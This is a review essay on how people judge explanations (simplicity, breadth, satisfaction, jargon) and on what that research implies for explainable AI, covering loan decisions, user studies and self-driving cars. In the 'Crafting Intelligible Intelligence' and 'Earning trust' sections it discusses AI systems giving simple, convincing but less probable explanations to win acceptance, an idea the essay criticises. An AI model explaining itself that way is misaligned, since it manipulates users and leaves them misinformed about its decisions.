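Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation depends on how probable it was before the evidence (its prior) and how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true (its likelihood). In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) tested which of these judgments simplicity affects. They gave 233 adults disease stories without frequencies. On average, participants gave the one-disease explanation a higher prior than the two-disease explanation (33% against 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%). Even after the researchers allowed for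 these differences, participants rated the simpler explanation about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale, both for how probable and how satisfying it was.

Another 233 adults received priors and likelihoods taken from the first group's answers, so they did not have to guess them. The unexplained advantage of the simpler explanation fell to 13 points for probability. For satisfaction it fell only to 24, a drop that was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity less when they have better information about probability, but still find simple explanations satisfying for other reasons, perhaps because they are easier to process. If so, how satisfying an explanation feels is a poorer guide to its truth than a direct estimate of its probability.

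Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2024), proposed that some of the error arises because people forget about absent causes. For example, an antique clock might be prone to three independent and equally common faults: misplaced spring-plugs, which make it both run slow and skip hours; worn gears, which make it run slow; and a winding malfunction, which makes it skip hours. The table gives the probability that a clock has only misplaced spring-plugs and the probability that it has only the other two faults, along with the figures that result from ignoring the absent faults.

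| How common each fault is | Spring-plugs only | Gears and winding only | Spring-plugs, ignoring the others | Gears and winding, ignoring spring-plugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 12.8% | 3.2% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% of clocks | 3.2% | 12.8% | 80% | 64% |

When faults are rare, the simpler explanation comes out as more likely whether or not one takes the absent faults into account. When faults are common, a clock is rarely free of two of them, so the explanation with two faults is four times as likely as the one with a single fault. Someone who ignores the absent faults will still prefer the single-fault explanation.

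Three studies with 982 participants compared rare and common causes. Even though the explanations stated which causes were absent, people tended to ignore the absences and favored simple explanations too strongly. The bias shrank when the effects could occur only if the other causes were absent, or when the stories described an absence as a cause with effects of its own. Most diseases and mechanical faults are rare, so this bias probably does little harm in ordinary diagnosis.

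### When people prefer more causes

Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied explanations from outside the laboratory. They took 24 from Explain Like I'm Five, an internet forum where people ask for accessible answers to questions about history, law, public health and other subjects, and had 235 people rate one each. Explanations that people found more complex received higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.49). So did those with more unexplained causes (0.64), which is the reverse of what Pacer and Lombrozo's work would suggest. Zemla and colleagues propose that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

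Explanations on a forum differ in many other ways, and those with more causes might also have been better written. When the analysis controlled for length and writing, the link between causes and quality weakened and fell just short of statistical significance. Nobody in the study had to choose between a simple and a complex explanation of the same facts, but the usual advice to prefer simplicity applies when competing explanations are otherwise equal.

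Causal structure probably matters more. In the disease experiments, either one cause or two could explain the same symptoms. In history or social policy, several causes often work together, and an explanation that names only one may be incomplete. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a test of this idea with 544 adults. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest when the two causes acted together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third structure.

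This reply largely reconciles the findings, but it narrows the original claim, since people do not favor fewer causes as a general rule. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that some preferences for complexity reflect reasonable judgments of probability, and leave open whether all do.

The evidence on breadth is mixed too. In one study that Lombrozo reviews, people thought a disease was a better explanation if it accounted for three of a patient's symptoms than if it accounted for one, even when they knew that the patient had the disease. They therefore did not value breadth only as a sign of truth. But breadth can also count against an explanation. Suppose a patient has abnormal levels of alanine, and the result of a valine test has not arrived. One disease causes abnormal levels of only alanine, and another causes abnormal levels of both. People tend to favor the first disease, although the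 missing result is no evidence for either. They may guess that the valine level is normal, because abnormal levels are rare, and then treat the guess as evidence.

### Satisfaction and learning

Explanatory preferences might still be worth having if they help people learn. Lombrozo and Emily Liquin, a psychologist then at New York University, developed this idea in 2023 as the "picky with a purpose" hypothesis. Someone who notices a soggy piecrust may wonder why it is soggy, but not why the clock shows 1:37 at that moment. An answer about how the pie was baked will satisfy them, but one about the big bang will not. According to the hypothesis, this selectiveness is part of why explaining helps people learn.

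The hypothesis predicts that people will have more explanation-seeking curiosity, the desire to know why or how something is so, when the answer is likely to teach them something useful. It also predicts that they will feel more explanatory satisfaction when an answer has taught them something useful. Lombrozo and Liquin note that useful learning can't simply mean whatever people like in an explanation, or the hypothesis would be circular.

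The prediction about curiosity has fairly good support. The curiosity studies described earlier measured only what people expected to learn, but Liquin and colleagues later used a task in which a mathematical model could calculate how informative an answer was likely to be. People were more curious about questions whose answers were likely to be more informative according to the model.

Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) had people read explanations, such as why the pyramids had temples, and rate how satisfying they were, along with other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were how much people thought they had learned and how useful they thought the explanation would be.

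To test whether perceived learning causes satisfaction, the researchers then gave people a fake assessment of which explanations each person would learn from best. They labeled explanations "high" or "low" at random. Participants believed they had learned more from those labeled "high" and also found them more satisfying. Satisfaction also influenced perceived learning, as people who judged an explanation satisfying were more likely to think they had learned from it.

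Several of these studies also measured what people had learned, with multiple-choice tests or by asking them to recall the explanation. Satisfaction was only modestly and inconsistently related to the results, and so was people's own sense of how much they had learned. The prediction therefore holds for how much people think they have learned, but has little support for how much they have actually learned. The fake assessment raises the same problem for the hypothesis, because a random label was enough to make an explanation seem both instructive and satisfying.

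### Jargon and other misleading cues

People cannot directly measure what they have learned from an explanation, so they rely on signs such as how complex it is or how easily they can follow it. These signs can mislead, for example when an explanation includes technical language. In research that Lombrozo describes, experts and non-experts judged good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and some of the explanations included mostly irrelevant neuroscience. The non-experts could usually tell good from bad, but the neuroscience made them worse at it, chiefly by making the bad explanations seem less bad. Irrelevant mathematics had a similar effect on how people judged the summary of a scientific paper.

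Lombrozo suggested in 2016 that such errors come from a reasonable habit. Jargon is often a sign of expertise, so laypeople may assume that it contains or points to the information that would complete the explanation. In Zemla's study, too, people gave higher ratings to explanations they thought an expert had written. Deferring to experts is sensible for people who can't check the details, but it gives them no way to notice when the technical terms explain nothing. Lombrozo returned to the subject with Francisco Cruz in *How Laypeople Evaluate Scientific Explanations Containing Jargon* (2025).

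### Can indirect benefits save the hypothesis?

Lombrozo and Liquin suggest that people's sense of having learned may still be "reliable enough," but the test results give little reason to think so. They argue more convincingly that the benefits are indirect, because people who are dissatisfied with an explanation keep looking and may find real patterns. Young children, for example, are more likely to seek further information after an incomplete explanation. In another study, children who had to explain what they saw then asked more informative questions and solved a causal problem more efficiently.

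This evidence supports the idea that looking for a good explanation is useful. It fits Brockbank and Walker's experiments with fishing lures, in which explaining helped people think of the right rule but did not make them rate it more highly. It is much weaker evidence that satisfying explanations are instructive, and Lombrozo and Liquin say that researchers still need to test whether being selective improves learning in the long run.

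The argument also assumes that bad explanations leave people dissatisfied. When irrelevant neuroscience or a random label makes a poor explanation feel adequate, people have less reason to keep looking. This is probably most dangerous when the explanation comes from someone else, who may want to persuade more than to inform. Designers of AI systems also have to choose which of these aims to put first.

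## What explanations of AI systems should give their users

Lombrozo left explanation in AI aside in her 2006 article. Computer scientists later brought her work into "explainable AI," the field concerned with making AI systems' decisions understandable to people.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications. Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued that most researchers working on explanation in AI relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who build a system are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Miller took from Lombrozo the ideas that explanations mainly serve learning, that people often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one, and that explaining helps people generalize. Miller inferred from this last idea that people should need fewer explanations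 the longer they use a system, because they will learn to predict what it will do.

That inference goes beyond the evidence, because people in most of Lombrozo's experiments on learning worked out explanations for themselves, while users of AI systems usually receive them ready-made. In research on the self-explanation effect, people who only read the material learned less than people who explained it.

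In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) used Lombrozo's finding about simplicity to ask whether AI systems should exploit human limitations or protect people from them. A system could offer a simple, plausible but unlikely explanation to convince people to accept its conclusion, or it could teach them what is most likely true. Lombrozo's disease experiments show that these aims can conflict, but they can't show which should take priority.

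### A table and an equation

Lombrozo has since worked with the cognitive scientist Huili Chen, the philosopher Stephen Grimm and the computer scientist Olga Russakovsky on a related question, what it means to understand something. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the question with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of test questions right. The other calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and gets only 76% right because the equation ignores air resistance.

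On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it. The equation represents how distance depends on time, whereas the table only lists pairs of numbers, so the system with the equation understands falling objects better despite its lower score. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what a system can do, so the system with the table understands better if only the test score counts. But if the table only has entries for whole seconds, it can't give the distance for 2.5 seconds, while the equation gives about 31 meters. An ability-based account can therefore favor the equation too if it includes new cases.

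One problem for a model-based account is that a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it doesn't seem to understand it. Defenders of an ability-based account have to specify which ability a good score reveals, since a system that predicts how objects fall in a vacuum may or may not understand falling objects in general. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, and they consider adding requirements about a system's history or subjective experience.

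They apply the same distinctions to people trying to understand AI. A model-based approach helps people form a picture of a system's inner workings, as researchers have done by extracting knowledge from the game-playing system AlphaZero. An ability-based approach helps them answer "what if things had been different?" questions about a system's behavior. People can also learn about a system's history from some of its training data, which may reveal biases.

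Designers who follow this advice would say which kind of understanding they want to produce, but they would still have to work out which kind a borrower or a doctor needs. The advice is also a reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings alone because, as Chen and colleagues note, people's feeling that they understand something is not a reliable sign that they do.

### Earning trust

One view is that a good explanation satisfies users and earns their trust. A useful system does little good if people refuse to use it. Weld and Bansal cite evidence that people are happier with an algorithm's decisions, and more likely to accept them, when the decisions are explained. They compare such users to a patient who needs a kidney removed and asks the doctor why, even if the patient won't fully understand the answer.

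According to Miller, if the goal is trust, a system's designers might give simplicity, generality and fit with the user's beliefs at least as much weight as probability. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if it gets people to act in some positive way.

Lombrozo's experiments support the prediction that people will like simple explanations, but they give little reason to expect that users who like an explanation will be well informed. Trusting a system helps users only when the system is trustworthy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations even when these were wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which reviews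 the research, reports that explanations improve people's decisions in some settings and encourage uncritical agreement in others.

### Answering the user's question

Another view is that an explanation should answer the particular question a user has. Miller emphasizes that it should address the right contrast, unlike Willie Sutton's answer about the banks. Suppose a program identifies an animal in a picture as a beetle. If the user wonders why it didn't choose "spider," the answer is that the animal has six legs. That answer doesn't help someone who expected "bee," since bees also have six legs.

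Users often leave this contrast unstated. Miller suggests that a system could then compare the case with a normal one. Someone diagnosed with glaucoma from a scan, for example, could see how that scan differs from those of typical people without the disease.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, offer a mathematical version of this view. They model explanation as a conversation in which a speaker tries to help a listener make a decision. They measure how good an explanation is by how much hearing it increases the reward the listener can expect.

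In one of their examples, Bob sees a pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy targets that it will peck. The pigeon pecks at anything red, but Bob knows only that it pecks at scarlet. As far as he knows, it might also peck at crimson, blue, both or neither. If he thinks these four possibilities are equally likely, he has a 1 in 4 chance of buying exactly the right colors. Alice then tells him that the pigeon pecked because the target is red. Bob can rule out blue, because a helpful speaker would have said "because it is colored" if the pigeon pecked at every color. He now buys scarlet and crimson. If only the right purchase earns a point, the explanation raises his expected score from ¼ to 1, so its goodness is ¾. "Because it is scarlet" would also be true, but it would lead him to leave out crimson.

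The broader explanation is better here because it helps Bob choose. This gives a reason why people prefer broad explanations, and it fits Lombrozo and Carey's hypothesis that explanations provide information that people can use in other situations. It also implies that the best explanation for someone with unusual needs may lack the usual virtues.

Speakers often don't know what their listeners want to do. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in as many situations as possible. Suppose a house burns only when it has a thatched roof and there is a drought, and droughts are more common than thatched roofs. The speaker should mention the roof, because replacing it would prevent a fire in every drought.

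In these examples, the speaker knows the true causes and only wants to help, but a company may not know exactly why its AI system reached a decision, and may have reasons to discourage complaints. Lombrozo's work supports the idea that a why-question limits which answers are relevant, but it doesn't show how a system could find out which contrast a user has in mind.

### Predicting new decisions

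A third view is that explanations should let people predict what a system will do. Weld and Bansal call a system intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing one feature of a case would change the result, and can reliably adjust how the system responds to that change. Lombrozo's findings fit this view best, because people who explained in her experiments were often better at classifying new examples.

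To see what such a standard requires, suppose a bank's AI system refuses Ana a loan. Her debt payments take up 45% of her income, and she has been in her job for two years. The system refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, unless they have been in their job for at least five years.

The bank could tell Ana that her debt accounts for 80% of the refusal and her short time in the job for 20%, or it could state the pattern and its exception. Researchers could compare these explanations by showing each to a different group of people and asking both groups to predict the system's decisions about new applicants.

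| Invented applicant | Debt payments | Time in job | System's decision | What Ana's weights suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 38% of income | 1 year | Approves | Unclear: less debt, but less time in the job |
| Carla | 55% of income | 7 years | Approves | Probably a refusal: more debt, which mattered most |
| Dev | 42% of income | 4 years | Refuses | Unclear: better than Ana on both counts |

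The pattern gives the right answer for all three, but if the bank left out the exception, people would get the wrong answer for Carla. Lombrozo's work on overgeneralization suggests this is a real risk, since people who explained kept relying on patterns that had exceptions. Those experiments did not test whether stating the exceptions in advance would have helped.

Researchers call this kind of test forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) combines it with counterfactual simulation, in which people change a fact about a case to get a different decision. Ana could get the loan by reducing her debt payments to 40% of her income or by waiting three years. She can see from the weights that she should reduce her debt payments, but not by how much.

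A fair test of an explanation needs a group that receives no explanation, because people can guess many loan decisions from common sense. It should report results for the exceptions separately, because a high average could hide failures on them. It should also measure satisfaction separately from performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), for example, participants practiced, took a test and then rated their satisfaction and how much the AI agent's explanations had helped.

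The stated pattern works better in the loan example because the system follows a short rule. Suppose instead that the system started with 100 points, subtracted one for each percentage point of income that goes to debt, added five for each year in the job, and approved scores of at least 70. Ana would score 100 − 45 + 10 = 65. If she knew the points, she could work out that she needs to cut her debt payments to 40% of her income or stay in her job for another year. For such a system, a full list of weights would be better than a rough rule. Weld and Bansal make the same point about linear models, which add up the effects of separate features. But the list has to show how much a change in each feature would change the score. Ana's first list showed only how much each feature had contributed to one refusal.

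Many AI systems are too complicated for either kind of explanation to be exact. Weld and Bansal therefore recommend letting users ask further questions until they are satisfied with their understanding, but a simple explanation may satisfy them too soon.

Being able to predict a system's decisions is also only a minimum. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats this ability as evidence that people have learned something about the rule behind the decisions, but notes that they and the AI won't necessarily perform better together.

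### Prediction and satisfaction in user studies

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated the price of a house and the price an AI system would predict. They also chose whether to rely on the AI or make their own estimate. The study compared four conditions: no explanation; importance scores for each feature; "point counterfactuals," which describe one specific change that would alter the prediction; and "interval counterfactuals," which use ranges. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier research had found from point counterfactuals.

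Other experiments show that satisfaction and prediction don't always improve together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's predictions. In another, by Wang and Yin, counterfactual explanations improved predictions but did not reliably make people more confident.

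In an older study that Miller reviews, Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of a music service's explanations of its song recommendations. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort. Complete but inaccurate explanations helped understanding more than accurate but incomplete ones, but they reduced trust. A designer who judged these explanations only by trust could have rejected some that taught people a good deal.

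People who use language models need to notice when an answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones. Sources let people check an answer against something other than the model's own account, though they presumably won't help if the links are broken or the material is poor. The study recommends judging explanations by whether they lead to appropriate reliance, as well as by how fluent or satisfying they are.

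### Why did the car stop?

Much of the research on counterfactual explanations has used simple systems, but Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied a more complicated case in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic, and each person watched seven of 14 scenes. They told half the participants that the main vehicle was a self-driving car and the others only that it was a car. For each scene, participants described what the car did, explained why it acted as it did to reach its goal and what had influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently.

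Another 382 people then rated 986 of these responses, none of which were plain descriptions. They rated explanations slightly higher when the writers had been asked about goals (by an estimated 0.09) or influences (0.10) than when they had been asked about changes. The best predictor of both perceived quality and trust was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained language about purposes.

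Raters gave similar ratings to explanations written about self-driving cars and those written about ordinary cars. But the rating questions referred to a self-driving car in both cases, so this result is mainly about how people write explanations. Counterfactuals were also at a disadvantage, because the question about changes asked people to describe a different scene in which the car would act differently, while raters judged how well each response explained what the car had actually done.

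Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether explanations by purpose helped anyone predict the car's behavior. They contrast their results with an experiment by Celar and Byrne, in which participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones for an app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. They also report that counterfactuals have helped people predict what such systems do. The preference for explanations by purpose may therefore depend on how much a system seems to act like an agent.

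Explanations by purpose can help people predict a car's behavior if the purpose really guides it. In one of the scenes, a ball rolls onto the road and the car brakes sharply before a child appears from behind a truck. Someone who hears that the car braked to protect children might expect it to slow down near any parked truck that could hide a child. If the car had reacted only to the ball, that expectation would be wrong. Lombrozo and Carey's work suggests a stricter standard than the ratings do, namely that the purpose should have helped cause the behavior through a process that follows a general pattern.

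### From invented categories to AI systems

In Lombrozo's robot experiments, a simple rule covered every example, and people could look for it with all the evidence in front of them. An AI system may rely on thousands or millions of factors, and there may be no short rule that describes it well. A borrower like Ana also sees only one decision, so she can't check a stated pattern against other cases. Even if she learns the pattern correctly, the bank may later change it by retraining the system.

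The researchers also defined which robots were glorps, so participants who learned the rule learned the right answer. But an AI system can follow a wrong rule. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and counted a history of asthma as a sign of *lower* risk, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model performed well on test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to a patient with asthma who had not received that treatment.

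A doctor who knew about this pattern could have predicted the model's output and recognized the mistake, because the pattern conflicts with medical knowledge. An explanation that left out asthma might have been simpler and closer to what doctors already believed. Given the preferences Lombrozo has documented, they might well have liked it better, but it would have hidden the error.
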